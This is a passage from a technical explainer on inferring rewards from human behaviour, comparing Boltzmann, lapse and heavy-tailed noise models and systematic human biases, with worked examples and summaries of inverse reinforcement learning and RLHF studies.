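Every extra coefficient gives the learner another way to attribute a choice that doesn't fit to noise. In the extreme case, the learner picks a separate β for each choice to make that choice as probable as possible. If a candidate reward favors the option chosen, the learner makes β very large and the probability approaches 1. If not, it sets β to 0, and with two options the probability is one half. A choice that loses 100 units of reward then counts against the candidate exactly as much as one that loses 0.01.

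The driver in the earlier example never errs, has a weight of 1 on time and 0.5 on quiet, and once takes a road that is one unit slower and three units quieter. With β̂ = 5 and weight vectors of length 1, this choice is about 135 times as likely under the true reward as under a reward that ignores quiet. With a free β for every choice, it is only twice as likely. If β could also be negative, the choice would provide no evidence for either reward, because the learner could treat it as a deliberate attempt to pick the worse road.

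Using one β for many choices avoids this, but it distorts the inferred reward when the noise varies between choices. A compromise is to let β depend on something the learner can observe other than the choice, such as the time of day or how long the person had to decide. The learner can then attribute a late-night mistake to tiredness only if it also predicts more mistakes on other late nights.

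## Rare large errors and the shape of the noise

In the Boltzmann model, each extra unit of reward lost through a mistake makes that mistake rarer by the same factor, about exp(β). Changing β changes how often the model predicts mistakes, but the decline stays exponential. However, people also daydream or press the wrong button, and how often they do so may have little to do with how much reward they lose.

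Suppose a driver cares only about time and loses 1 unit of reward per ten minutes of travel. On ordinary mornings, the driver chooses between two roads that differ by one minute, or 0.1 units. The learner compares this true reward with a rival reward, under which the slower road is better by 0.1 units because it is prettier. At β̂ = 2, each morning on the faster road multiplies the odds on the true reward by exp(0.2), and each morning on the slower road divides them by the same factor. Evidence in nats is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the odds change, so one nat changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7, and each ordinary choice provides 0.2 nats of evidence for one reward or the other.

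One morning the driver daydreams, misses an exit and ends up on a coast road that takes 100 minutes longer. The delay lowers the true reward by 10, but under the rival reward the view exactly makes up for it. The Boltzmann probability of missing the exit is 1/(1 + exp(20)) under the true reward, or about 1 in 485 million, and 1/2 under the rival. This one mistake is therefore 20 − log 2 ≈ 19.3 nats of evidence for the rival over the true reward. To outweigh it, the driver must take the faster road on about 97 more mornings than the slower one. If the driver's β really is 2, they take the faster road only 55 percent of the time, so building that lead takes nearly 1,000 mornings on average.

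Now suppose the learner assumes that the driver has a 1 percent chance of choosing at random on each choice. Psychologists call such a random choice a lapse. The probability of missing the exit under the true reward is then about 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.005. The evidence against the true reward falls to log(0.5/0.005) ≈ 4.6 nats, and about 24 net ordinary choices outweigh it.

Lowering β̂ is a poor substitute. At β̂ = 0.53, the blunder also provides 4.6 nats of evidence, but an ordinary choice provides only 0.053, so the learner still needs about 87 ordinary choices to offset the blunder.

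### Four noise forms

The same calculation works for other noise forms. Let P(Δ) be the probability, under the true reward, of choosing the worse of two options when its reward is lower by Δ. If the rival reward makes both options equally good, one such choice gives log(1/2) − log P(Δ) of evidence against the true reward, which grows with Δ as fast as −log P(Δ) does.

- **Gaussian noise.** The hidden shocks of the economists' model come from a normal distribution instead of a Gumbel one. The person makes a mistake when the difference between the two options' shocks exceeds Δ. This difference is also normal, with some standard deviation s, so P(Δ) = Φ(−Δ/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For large Δ, −log P(Δ) is roughly Δ²/(2s²).
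- **Boltzmann noise.** P(Δ) = 1/(1 + exp(βΔ)), so −log P(Δ) = log(1 + exp(βΔ)), which is close to βΔ for large Δ.
- **Power-law noise.** The odds against the mistake are (1 + Δ)^k, so −log P(Δ) is close to k log(1 + Δ).
- **Boltzmann noise with lapses.** With probability ε the person picks at random, so P(Δ) = (1 − ε)/(1 + exp(βΔ)) + ε/2. The first term vanishes as Δ grows but the second doesn't, so −log P(Δ) can never exceed log(2/ε).

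Gaussian and Boltzmann noise are light-tailed, and the other two forms are heavy-tailed. The four forms can be hard to distinguish when the observed mistakes are small. In the table, a mistake that lowers the reward by 1 has a probability of about 12 percent under every form. The first three rows show the evidence against the true reward, measured in nats.

| Cost of the mistake | Gaussian | Boltzmann | Power law | Boltzmann with 1% lapses |
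|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 72 | 19.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 |
| Net ordinary choices needed to outweigh a cost of 10 | about 380 | 97 | 23 | 24 |

The power law requires slightly fewer ordinary choices than the lapse model because each one provides more evidence, 0.28 nats. But its penalty keeps growing with the size of the mistake. For a mistake of size 100, the penalty is 12.6 nats under the power law and still only 4.6 under the lapse model.

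Including a lapse rate in the model matters much more than its exact value. With ε = 0.1 percent, about 35 net ordinary choices outweigh the missed exit, and with ε = 5 percent, about 16 do.

The lapse model also treats small mistakes differently from large ones. Under the true reward, a mistake that lowers the reward by 1 has a 4 percent chance of being a lapse, while one that lowers it by 3 has a 67 percent chance and one that lowers it by 10 is almost certainly a lapse. A model with lapses but no Boltzmann part wouldn't make this distinction. Rawat and Rust describe one such rule, ε-greedy, which reinforcement-learning programs use to explore. The program takes the action that looks best, except for a fixed share of the time, when it acts at random. A learner that assumed people behave this way would count a one-minute mistake as heavily as a 100-minute one.

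### Disasters that look mild

So far the learner has chosen between two fixed rewards. If it can instead fit the size of each loss, ignoring lapses makes it underestimate the worst losses. Suppose a person faces two options, one of which is a disaster, and lapses 1 percent of the time, choosing at random. They pick the disaster 0.5 percent of the time, whether the loss is 10 or 100. A learner that assumes Boltzmann noise with β̂ = 2 and no lapses infers a loss of log(199)/2 ≈ 2.6 in both cases.

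This could lead the learner to make bad decisions. Suppose a plan saves the person 1 unit but carries a 3 percent risk of a disaster that would lose them 100. The expected loss from the risk is 3, but the learner calculates 0.08 and accepts the plan. A learner that knows the lapse rate avoids this error, but it can tell from these choices only that the loss from the disaster is large, not whether it is 10 or 100, so its estimate of the size depends on its prior.

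### How often people lapse

Psychophysicists, who study how perception depends on physical signals, face the same problem when they measure how well someone detects a faint pattern. Wichmann and Hill (2000), in *The psychometric function I*, model an observer who must say which of two displays contains the pattern:

P(correct) = 0.5 + (0.5 − λ)F(x).

F rises from 0 to 1 as the signal strength x increases, and λ is the error rate that remains when the signal is very strong. If the observer guesses during a lapse, λ is half the lapse rate, because half the guesses are right. The slope of F has a role similar to that of β, since it measures how quickly choices improve as the right answer becomes clearer.

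Wichmann and Hill give an example of how much one lapse can matter. An observer has completed 299 of 300 trials and has made no mistakes at the highest signal strength. On the last trial, also at that strength, the observer blinks and guesses wrong. With the lapse rate λ fixed at 0, the estimated slope drops from 1.045 to 0.560. With λ free to vary between 0 and 0.06, the slope is 1.062.

They also simulated observers with values of λ between 0 and 0.05. When the fitted model fixed λ at 0, it underestimated the slope by up to 30 percent. More trials narrowed the confidence intervals without reducing this bias, so with 960 trials the true value was often outside the 95 percent interval. Estimating λ removed almost all the bias with 480 or more trials. Fixing λ at a small positive value worked only if that value was within about 0.01 of the truth, so the exact rate matters more for estimating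 a slope than for choosing between the driver's two rewards.

In Wichmann's experiments, the fitted λ varied between 0 and 0.05, even for a single observer. This corresponds to a lapse rate of up to 10 percent if observers guess when they lapse. People may lapse less often when a mistake has consequences, so these numbers are better evidence that lapses happen than of how often they happen in everyday decisions. Wichmann and Hill also warn that the fitted λ is a poor estimate of the true lapse rate, because lapses are rare and noticeable only on easy trials.

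According to the website of the Palamedes Toolbox, software for fitting these curves, data contain almost no information about the lapse rate unless some trials are so easy that performance has nearly reached its ceiling. The same should hold for reward inference. If a learner sees a driver choose only between roads that differ by a minute or two, it can't distinguish lapses from ordinary noise, because that requires some choices where the right answer is obvious.

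### Blunders at chess

Chess provides a rare opportunity to measure the cost of people's mistakes, because computers can evaluate every legal move better than the players can. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, used a chess program to evaluate the moves in more than 6,000 games. They grouped the games by the players' official ratings, from 1600 (amateurs) to 2700 (elite grandmasters), and fitted this model to each group:

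p_i = p_0^(1/y_i), with y_i = exp(−(δ_i/s)^c).

Here p_0 is the probability of the best move, and δ_i is the loss from move i, on a scale that compresses large losses. The parameter s describes how well players notice small differences, and c describes how consistently they avoid bad moves. The fitted values of c were between 0.430 and 0.545.

An exponent below 1 would give a heavy tail if the probabilities were proportional to y_i. But here y_i is inside another exponent, so −log p_i = −log p_0 × exp((δ_i/s)^c), which grows much faster. Suppose s = 0.1 and c = 0.5, the position is even and players find the best move half the time. The log-odds of the best move over one that loses half a pawn are then about 4.5 nats, rising to 9 for a loss of one pawn, 18 for two and 38 for four. The log-odds are thus close to proportional to the loss, as in the Boltzmann model.

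We still can't tell from the fit how often people make very large blunders. Regan and Haworth got similar results from other curves, including one under which −log p_i grows only as a power of the loss. They explain that the curves nearly coincide for small mistakes. Their program also stopped evaluating a move once it found it was more than four pawns worse than the best one, and they left out positions where either side was more than three pawns ahead.

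The shape of the tail also depends on how we measure the severity of errors. Regan and Haworth were glad that their scale reduced the difference between a two-pawn and a five-pawn blunder, because either may lose the game. If a player makes both blunders equally often, their errors are heavy-tailed when measured in pawns but may be light-tailed when measured in chance of winning. A learner that measures errors in the wrong unit can therefore also assume the wrong form of noise.

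A model can match the overall frequency of mistakes while badly misjudging the probability of individual moves. *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017) describes this problem in an extended version of the chess model, which allows for moves that look better or worse at first than they turn out to be. Fitted to 26,450 positions, the extended model matched how often players chose the best move, the second-best move and so on several times more closely than the old version did. But in one opening position, it gave a probability of 0.00000001 to a move that players had chosen in 94 of 911 games. That number was the minimum the programmer had set, and the formula itself gives about 10⁻⁶³.

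Players know this opening from past games, so it isn't a fair test of the model's accuracy. But it shows why a model that fits well on average can still be unreliable for reward inference, which multiplies the probabilities of individual choices. The floor reduces the evidence that one such move provides against a correct model from about 145 nats to 18, so it works like a very small lapse rate.

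### Giving each action its own reliability

Zheng, Liu and Ni (2014), in *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, assume that most actions are nearly optimal and a few are badly wrong. They give each action its own coefficient α between 0 and 1, which multiplies the optimal Q-values in the softmax. If α were unconstrained within this range, the method could dismiss any action as noise, so they add a prior that favors α close to 1 but allows a few values near 0. They write α = exp(−γ²) and put a Laplace distribution on γ, which has a sharp peak at 0 and long tails. The method alternates between estimating how reliable each action is under the current reward and re-estimating the reward with less weight on unreliable actions.

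A mistake with a large loss Δ is believable only if α is below about 1/Δ, which requires |γ| to be above √(log Δ). Under a Laplace prior on γ, this has probability exp(−b√(log Δ)), where b sets how quickly the prior's tails fall. The evidence against the true reward therefore grows only as √(log Δ), even more slowly than under power-law noise. A Gaussian prior on γ would give power-law noise, with the evidence growing as log Δ.

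Zheng and colleagues compared these two priors with ordinary Bayesian IRL on simulated grids, where 10 percent of the trajectories were far noisier than the rest. The Laplace version recovered the reward most accurately and was best at identifying the noisy trajectories. Ordinary Bayesian IRL did poorly on every measure. The test favored the robust methods because the simulated mistakes came from a softmax with a low α, as those methods assume, and because Zheng and colleagues had tuned the strength of the prior.

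They also used data from more than 3,000 taxi trips over about 500 road segments in Shenzhen. Ten percent of the training trips were by vacant taxis or were obvious detours. The Laplace version was better than the other two methods at predicting held-out trips with passengers. As with the Pittsburgh taxis, nobody knows the drivers' true reward, so this test measures only prediction.

### Student-t methods

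The Student-t distribution looks like a normal distribution but has power-law tails. Ilboudo, Kobayashi and Sugimoto (2021), in *Adaptive t-Momentum-based Optimization for Unknown Ratio of Outliers in Amateur Data*, use it to train robots on demonstrations that mix expert and amateur behavior. Their robots copy actions and don't infer a reward, but the method's way of handling outliers could also apply to reward inference.

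A neural network learns by making many small adjustments, each based on a gradient calculated from a few examples. The method compares each new gradient with a running average and gives it the weight

w = (ν + d)/(ν + D),

where d is the number of adjustable parameters, D is the squared distance from the average in standardized units, and ν controls how heavy the tails are. For example, with d = 1 and ν = 3, a gradient ten standard deviations from the average gets about 1/34 of the weight of one right at the average. As ν increases, all the weights approach 1 and the method becomes ordinary training. Ilboudo and colleagues adjust ν during training, since nobody knows in advance what share of the data is bad. They report that the method made training more robust to imperfect demonstrations on two manipulation tasks with different robots.

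But an unusual gradient doesn't necessarily come from a mistake. A demonstrator who brakes hard once because a child runs into the road may produce a gradient unlike any other in the data.

### Correcting preference labels

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, propose a method called R3M for comparisons. It gives each comparison i its own correction δ_i:

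P(chosen over rejected) = 1/(1 + exp(−(m_i + δ_i))),

where m_i is the inferred reward of the chosen option minus that of the rejected one. The method charges λ for each unit of correction, so most corrections should stay at zero. For a given reward, the best correction is log(1/λ − 1) − m_i, or zero if that is negative.

This caps the influence of a single comparison on the inferred reward. Under the Boltzmann model, that influence equals the probability the model gave to the opposite answer, which is nearly 1 for an answer that contradicts a large difference in reward. R3M limits it to λ. The evidence from a mistake still grows in proportion to the reward lost, but at a lower rate. In the example of the missed exit, R3M can at best reduce the number of net ordinary choices needed from 97 to 50. Once λ is below about 0.45, the cap also applies to ordinary choices, and lowering λ further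 weakens both kinds of evidence equally.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that R3M's reward estimate can be about as accurate as one from clean data, provided the corrupted comparisons don't outnumber the reward values to be estimated. But the proof uses a penalty equivalent to λ = 1. Since the pull of a comparison is always below 1, R3M makes no corrections at that setting and becomes ordinary maximum likelihood with bounded rewards. The theorem therefore doesn't show that R3M has an advantage.

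The evidence for R3M comes from experiments. One test, on three simulated robot tasks, reversed the labels of the pairs with the largest differences in true reward. These reversals are close to the rare, large errors discussed here. A score of 1 means the robot did as well as one trained on the true reward. Compared with standard training, R3M changed the score by between −0.04 and +0.12. At the highest error rate, neither method scored above 0.26.

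Some of the largest gains came in a test with ordinary Boltzmann noise, where the score on one task rose from 0.41 to 0.65. Very large mistakes are rare under that kind of noise, so the cap may help for some other reason, such as preventing the reward model from fitting random answers too closely. The scores also vary a lot across the ten runs in each condition. Bukharin and colleagues chose the settings of both methods by the robot's average return during training, which may favor the method with an extra setting to tune.

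They also tried the idea on direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Another language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, judged the results on 800 prompts per task. Adding the corrections raised the win rate against the starting model from 59.9 to 64.1 percent for dialogue and from 57.7 to 62.1 percent for summaries. A simpler method that discards doubtful comparisons and trains again did slightly better on summaries, at 62.6 percent, but much worse on dialogue, at 55.1 percent, and took twice as much computation.

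### When a deliberate choice looks like a slip

The tolerance that protects a learner from blunders can also make it ignore the most informative choices. Suppose the rival reward is the correct one, and the driver took the coast road on purpose. The learner starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the rival. With Boltzmann noise and β̂ = 2, this one trip moves the odds to about 240,000 to 1 in favor of the rival. With a 1 percent lapse rate, the odds are still 10 to 1 against the rival, and the learner treats the trip as a slip.

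A second trip along the coast would make the odds 10 to 1 in favor. Repetition distinguishes deliberate choices from mistakes as long as the mistakes are independent, but a mistake that recurs for the same reason would look just as deliberate. A person may also make an important choice only once, such as where to have an operation, and a learner that needs to see the choice twice can't learn from it.

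The number of options also matters, because a lapse among 40 options lands on any particular one with a probability of only ε/40. If the rival makes the chosen option clearly the best of the 40, the evidence for the rival is about log(40/0.01) ≈ 8.3 nats. Whether the model allows a lapse at each step or for a whole trajectory matters too. If lapses are independent at each step, a long, purposeful detour requires a separate lapse at every turn that takes the driver much further from work, and that many lapses quickly become implausible. In their experiments, Zheng and colleagues instead gave each trajectory a single reliability, so one low value could account for the entire trip.

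Zheng and colleagues note that taxi drivers without passengers follow a different policy because they want to find a customer quickly. The drivers of vacant taxis in their data were therefore not driving badly. Discounting those trips makes sense for learning how to get a passenger to a destination, but it discards good evidence about what taxi drivers want.

Mistakes are even harder to identify in preference labels. R3M flagged 1.2 percent of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8 percent of the summary comparisons as likely mistakes. Claude 3's choices matched the human labels less often for flagged comparisons than for the rest, which Bukharin and colleagues take as a sign that the method finds real errors. But a label that reflects a person's unusual preference would also conflict with both the reward model and Claude 3.

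Bukharin and colleagues also suggest using R3M when the true reward changes abruptly in some situations. The method can treat data from those situations as outliers, which improves the fit everywhere else but not there. For example, someone may prefer the faster of two robot movements in every comparison except the few where the arm passes close to a child. A learner that treats those few answers as errors would predict nearly all of the person's choices correctly, but the robot would still move its arm too close to the child.

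## Systematic errors treated as random noise

Random lapses can lead a person to any choice, but many human errors favor the same choice every time. A learner that treats these errors as random noise can infer the wrong rewards. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) illustrates this with a simulated person on a 5-by-5 grid of ice that contains holes and two rewards. The person plans at most four steps ahead. The reward at the bottom of the grid is within that range and the one at the top isn't, so the person walks to the bottom whatever the top reward is worth. Under Boltzmann noise, this route is likely only if the top reward isn't much better than the bottom one, so a learner that assumes such noise infers that the top reward is worth little.

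A simplified version without the holes shows how strong this conclusion can be. The near reward is worth 1 and the far one 4. The learner knows the near reward's value, considers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally likely for the far one, and assumes β̂ = 10. The person takes the near reward once. If the far reward were worth 4, someone with β = 10 would do this about once in 11 trillion tries. The learner therefore assigns a probability of 67 percent to a value of 0, 33 percent to a value of 1, and about 1 in 16 trillion to the true value, down from 1 in 5.

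A learner that knew about the four-step horizon would leave its beliefs about the far reward unchanged after this trip, because the person would have made the same choice whichever of the five values the reward had.

### Biases as changes to the Bellman equation

To compare many biases in the same way, Chan and colleagues start from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the most reward a person can expect from there on:

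V(s) = max_a Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)].

P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and γ is the discount factor. Each bias changes one part of the equation and has a parameter that sets its strength.

| Bias | Change to the equation |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | An average that favors better actions replaces the maximum |
| Illusion of control | The person raises each outcome's probability to a power n and rescales |
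| Optimism or pessimism | The person multiplies each outcome's probability by exp(ω × its value) and rescales |
| Prospect bias | Large gains and losses shrink to their logarithms, and losses get an extra weight c |
| Attention to extremes | The largest reward along the way matters instead of the sum |
| Short-sighted discounting | γ is too low |
| Short horizon | Rewards more than h steps away count for nothing |
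| Hyperbolic discounting | The person discounts the near future steeply and the far future little |

The experiment used 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states each have a reward with four possible values, which gives 64 candidate reward functions. A simulated person acted for 3, 15 or 30 steps, and the learner calculated the exact posterior over the candidates. The error measure was log loss, −log P(true reward | behavior), averaged over rewards and runs. A learner that ignores the behavior and keeps equal odds on all 64 candidates has a log loss of log 64, or 4.16 nats.

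A learner that assumed Boltzmann noise with β̂ = 10 did far worse than one with the correct model of the person's bias, and it could do worse than one that kept its prior. The loss from using the wrong model was also much larger than any difference in performance between correctly modeled biases. Chan and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated driving task.

Log loss has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average. In the example with the near and far rewards, a single trip produces a log loss of 30 nats. The comparison with the prior therefore shows that the posterior can be badly overconfident, but it doesn't measure how much reward a person would lose by following the learner's advice.

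### The right bias with the wrong size

Nobody knows exactly how many steps ahead a given person plans. Chan and colleagues therefore also tested a learner that assumed the correct type of bias but the wrong parameter. In many but not all cases, it still did much better than a learner that assumed Boltzmann noise.

The example suggests why. Say the far reward is six steps away and the person plans four steps ahead. A learner that assumes a horizon shorter than six steps predicts that the far reward won't affect the person's choice, so it draws no false conclusion about that reward. Only a learner that assumes a horizon of six steps or more repeats the Boltzmann learner's mistake.

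Chan and colleagues simulated people with a short horizon and a learner that assumed a low discount factor, then did the reverse. Both learners did better than the Boltzmann model, which assumes no short-sightedness. But the two kinds of short-sightedness can lead to different choices. If a reward of 1 is two steps away, someone with a discount factor of γ = 0.5 values it at 0.25. That person values a reward of 4 six steps away at only 0.06, but would walk past the near reward for a reward of 20 at that distance, which they value at 0.31. Someone with a four-step horizon would ignore the far reward however large it was.

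Some evidence suggests that real people plan over limited horizons. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) cites work on large-scale route prediction in which a model that looks ten steps ahead does at least as well as one with an unlimited horizon, though predicting routes well doesn't prove that the inferred reward is right. The paper proposes letting the depth of planning vary with the state, since a person may look further ahead in some situations than in others.

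All of this assumes that someone has specified the bias in advance. Other methods, including *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), try to learn from data how people err, but this creates other problems.

### What a known bias can reveal

Optimal behavior can reveal less about a person's preferences than biased behavior does. In one of the grids that Chan and colleagues use, a far-sighted person walks around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether the smaller reward nearby is worth 1 or nothing. Someone who plans five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth nothing. A learner that knows about the short horizon can therefore tell whether the nearby reward has value, though the same bias hides the value of the distant one.

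The driving task is similar. A driver wants to merge into a lane between two slower cars, and the learner has to infer which of four weights the driver puts on keeping up speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way under all four weights. A driver who plans three or five steps ahead merges if speed matters little, but swerves off the road to overtake if it matters a lot.

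| Planning horizon | Log loss (prior: 1.386) | Similarity of inferred and true weights | Return from acting on the inferred weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The log loss comes from Bayesian inference, and the last two columns come from a method that fits a single reward. A similarity of 1 means the weights point in the same direction, and a return of 1 matches the best trajectory. With a three-step horizon, the learner gains 0.696 nats, about as much as from a truthful answer to one yes-or-no question. With a seven-step horizon, it gains almost nothing.

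The last two columns are weaker evidence because they come from a single true reward, and because Chan and colleagues started the search for the weights at the correct answer to keep it from getting stuck elsewhere. The weights inferred from the three-step driver were closest to the truth, but acting on them earned slightly less than acting on the weights inferred from the five-step driver.

Random noise can also help a learner infer rewards. Chan and colleagues prove this with an example in which a person chooses between an option worth 0 and one worth 1, 2, 3 or more. A perfect chooser always takes the better option, so a learner can't tell from the choices how much it is worth. A person with β = 1 takes it 73 percent of the time if it is worth 1, 88 percent if it is worth 2, and 95 percent if it is worth 3. The proof assumes the learner knows these exact percentages. In practice, the learner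 would have to estimate them from many choices, and would also need to know β.

In the random decision problems, every bias except prospect bias had at least one setting at which 30 steps of biased behavior revealed more about the person's reward than 30 steps of perfect behavior. Optimism with ω = 3.16 revealed the most, followed by the illusion of control with n = 0.1, although at that setting the person underestimates their control and thinks that all possible outcomes are about equally likely. Chan and colleagues picked the best setting for each bias after trying a range, and many other settings made inference harder, so the result doesn't show that people's actual biases usually make their behavior more informative.

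Chan and colleagues suggest that people could be trained to behave short-sightedly when they demonstrate something to a robot. This would help only if the robot's model of them included that short-sightedness. They acknowledge that a robot needs a precise model of a bias to benefit from it, though an approximate one may be enough to avoid the worst errors.

### Fitting β to a biased person

Ghosal and colleagues tested a simpler remedy, keeping the Boltzmann model and fitting β to the biased behavior. They gave simulated people one of three biases: short-sighted discounting, attention to extremes, or optimism or pessimism. These people chose with β = 1, but according to values distorted by their bias. The default learner, with β̂ = 1, therefore assumed the right noise level but the wrong values. A second learner fitted β using known rewards, and an oracle was given the exact bias.

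For demonstrations, fitting β reduced regret when people were short-sighted or paid too much attention to extremes. It made no difference when they were optimistic or pessimistic, and regret rose as that bias got stronger. When a person was both short-sighted and too focused on extremes, regret was 0.37 for the default learner, 0.11 after fitting β, and 0.05 for the oracle. Each figure has an uncertainty of about 0.1, so the last two can't be distinguished. Fitting β also helped with short-sighted and extremes-focused drivers in a driving simulator.

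Short-sightedness can look just like noise. Suppose one path earns 0.5 more than another on each of ten steps. The total difference is 5, but a person with γ = 0.5 perceives a difference of only about 1. With β = 1, this person picks the better path 73 percent of the time, as often as a far-sighted person with β = 0.2 would. Someone with the same β who considers only the largest reward on each path perceives a difference of 0.5 and behaves like a far-sighted person with β = 0.1. In both cases, the bias shrinks the better path's perceived advantage without reversing it, so a lower β̂ fits the choices.

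Optimism can reverse a preference. A road that loses 1 or 5 with equal probability is worse on average, by 1, than a road that always loses 2. An optimist who distorts the probabilities as in the table, with ω = 1, thinks the good outcome has a 98 percent chance and expects to lose only 1.07 on the risky road. At β = 1, this person takes that road 72 percent of the time, which no positive β̂ can explain. When both roads have certain outcomes, the same person behaves exactly as β = 1 predicts. The best β̂ therefore depends on how much risk the choices involve, so a value fitted under one reward may be wrong under another.

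The diagnosis by Ghosal and colleagues is consistent with this. They calculated which β̂ would best fit each bias under every candidate reward, given unlimited data. The best-fitting β̂ varied little across rewards for short-sighted people and more for optimists. They then took one true reward and measured the KL divergence between the biased behavior and the behavior that the Boltzmann model predicts for each of many other rewards. Some of these predictions came close to short-sighted behavior, but none came close to behavior under very strong optimism or pessimism.

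Fitting β can recover the reward only if the true reward fits noticeably better than the others, which a stable β̂ and a close fit don't guarantee. With γ = 0.1, β̂ hardly varied and the Boltzmann model matched the behavior almost perfectly, but the learner that fitted β still did worse than the oracle because nearly every candidate reward fitted equally well. A person with γ = 0.1 reacts to little beyond the next tile, so β̂ is probably very low, and at a very low β̂ all rewards predict nearly random moves. Under very strong optimism, the candidates also fitted about equally, but all of them fitted badly. With attention to extremes, fitting β worked about as well as the oracle only at bias strengths where the fits differed widely between rewards.

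How a bias affects inference also depends on the type of feedback. For comparisons by short-sighted people, fitting β helped over a narrower range of γ, because even the oracle performed poorly outside that range. For emergency stops, the improvement was slight and not significant. Ghosal and colleagues point out that a wrong belief about what will happen next affects a demonstration but not a comparison of two completed paths. So a robot could ask for comparisons when its user seems too optimistic about what will happen next.

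The Boltzmann model did much worse in Chan and colleagues' experiments than in these. The main difference between the two studies is that Chan and colleagues fixed β̂ at 10, while Ghosal and colleagues fitted it. The studies also measured different things, since regret doesn't grow without limit when a learner is confidently wrong. In both, a learner with the correct model of the bias usually does better than one with any Boltzmann model.

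A lower β̂ may only delay the mistake. In the example with the near and far rewards, a learner with β̂ = 0.5 gives the true value of the far reward a probability of 9 percent after one trip, instead of 1 in 16 trillion. After five identical trips, this falls to about 1 in 660, because the learner counts one recurring error as five independent ones. The Boltzmann policy distribution avoids this by treating a person's recurring errors as part of one fixed policy. Ghosal and colleagues gave their learners only five responses, so their tests don't show whether fitting β would still help after many more responses.

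*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) tests whether a flexible enough noise model can absorb a bias. It simulates a driver with limited attention, who may overlook some of the cones and parked cars on the road. The learner knows the true reward and can try to explain the driver's behavior by adding an auxiliary reward and adjusting the discount factor, the rate of random choices, and β. In a simple scenario chosen to illustrate the problem, even the best combination of these failed to capture the behavior. A single fixed β is even less flexible. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* points out that using one amounts to assuming that people stray from their true rewards through uniform random noise rather than systematic bias.

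### Demonstrators who are still learning

People also make systematic errors because they are still learning how to do a task or what they like. Someone new to a robot arm gets better during the demonstrations, and someone new to jazz may not know whether they like it. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulate such a person on a 5-by-5 grid with one hole and two rewards, each worth a whole number from 0 to 4. There are therefore 25 candidate reward functions, and an algorithm that guesses at random assigns the true one a probability of 4 percent.

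The simulated person initially values every move at 0 and updates these estimates after each trip, using a standard method called Q-learning. The person chooses moves based on the current estimates, with β = 2. After observing 181 trips, a learner that assumed a fixed Boltzmann policy with the correct β still assigned the true reward a probability of just over 4 percent, averaged over 150 runs.

The most misleading trips were the earliest, when the person was still wandering almost at random and hadn't found out what the rewards were worth. Later trips fitted the assumed model better, but Bayes' rule multiplies the evidence from all trips, so good evidence from late trips first has to outweigh bad evidence from early ones. Giles and Chan see this as support for the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them. The opposite mistake was about as bad. A learner that expected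 the person to improve did little better than chance when the person had known the grid from the start.

As with short-sightedness, the learner didn't need to get the details exactly right. Giles and Chan varied a parameter λ between 0 and 1, which sets how much the person credits a move for rewards that come later in the trip. When the person had λ = 0.5, a learner that assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 gave the true reward a probability of at least 20 percent. The learner did about as badly as one that assumed a fixed policy only when the mismatch was largest.

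A learner's behavior can also reveal preferences that an expert's doesn't. If a machine has two buttons that each give an apple or a banana with equal probability, an expert knows that the choice makes no difference and presses either. A beginner who gets an apple and then tends to press the same button again probably likes apples. In the grid, beginners revealed more than experts at β = 2 but less at β = 10. These were all simulations, and Giles and Chan leave open whether people learn the way their model assumes.

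*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) proves what an observer can infer in the long run from two kinds of learner. One kind makes mistakes, but their average loss per choice shrinks to zero. An observer can find out what this learner likes best by assuming that their latest choice is the best one. But no method is guaranteed to learn how the other options compare, because the learner may rarely choose them.

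The other kind of learner keeps choosing with Boltzmann noise while their estimates of the rewards approach the truth. The observer can recover the reward itself by acting as if the person had never changed. If it knows β and the sum of all the rewards, it can calculate the share of choices that went to each option and find the reward that would produce those shares. For example, suppose a person with β = 1 is indifferent between two options for 100 choices, then learns that one is better by 2 and takes it 88 percent of the time. The observer infers a difference of 0.8 after 200 choices and 1.96 after 10,000.

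So ignoring the fact that people learn can eventually become harmless. The 181 trips in Giles and Chan's experiment may have been too few for that to happen, or some of the simulated people may never have explored enough to learn the true values, which Giles and Chan note can happen with their model.

### How accurate the model has to be

No model of human error will ever be perfect, and *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. The theorem applies when actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed model and any record of actions, the paper constructs a demonstrator whose behavior is arbitrarily close to the model, but whose reward the learner infers with a squared error more than half of the largest possible.

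The construction makes the demonstrator slightly more likely to pick the exact angles in the record. The affected ranges around those angles are so narrow that the overall behavior hardly changes. But the learner scores each reward by the probability density at the recorded angles, so a change there can completely alter which reward fits best. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since it requires a bias tailored to the data.

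Their more hopeful theorem limits the expected squared error:

E[‖θ̃ − θ\*‖²] ≤ (2/c) × D.

θ\* holds the parameters of the true reward and θ̃ those of the inferred one. D is the KL divergence between the person's real choices and the choices the model predicts under the true reward, averaged over the situations the person meets. The constant c measures how sharply the fit gets worse as the parameters move away from their best values. With unlimited data, the argument is short. The inferred reward fits at least as well as the true one, but the difference in fit can't exceed D, because a perfect fit would have a divergence of zero. If the two rewards were far apart, the difference would have to be larger than that.

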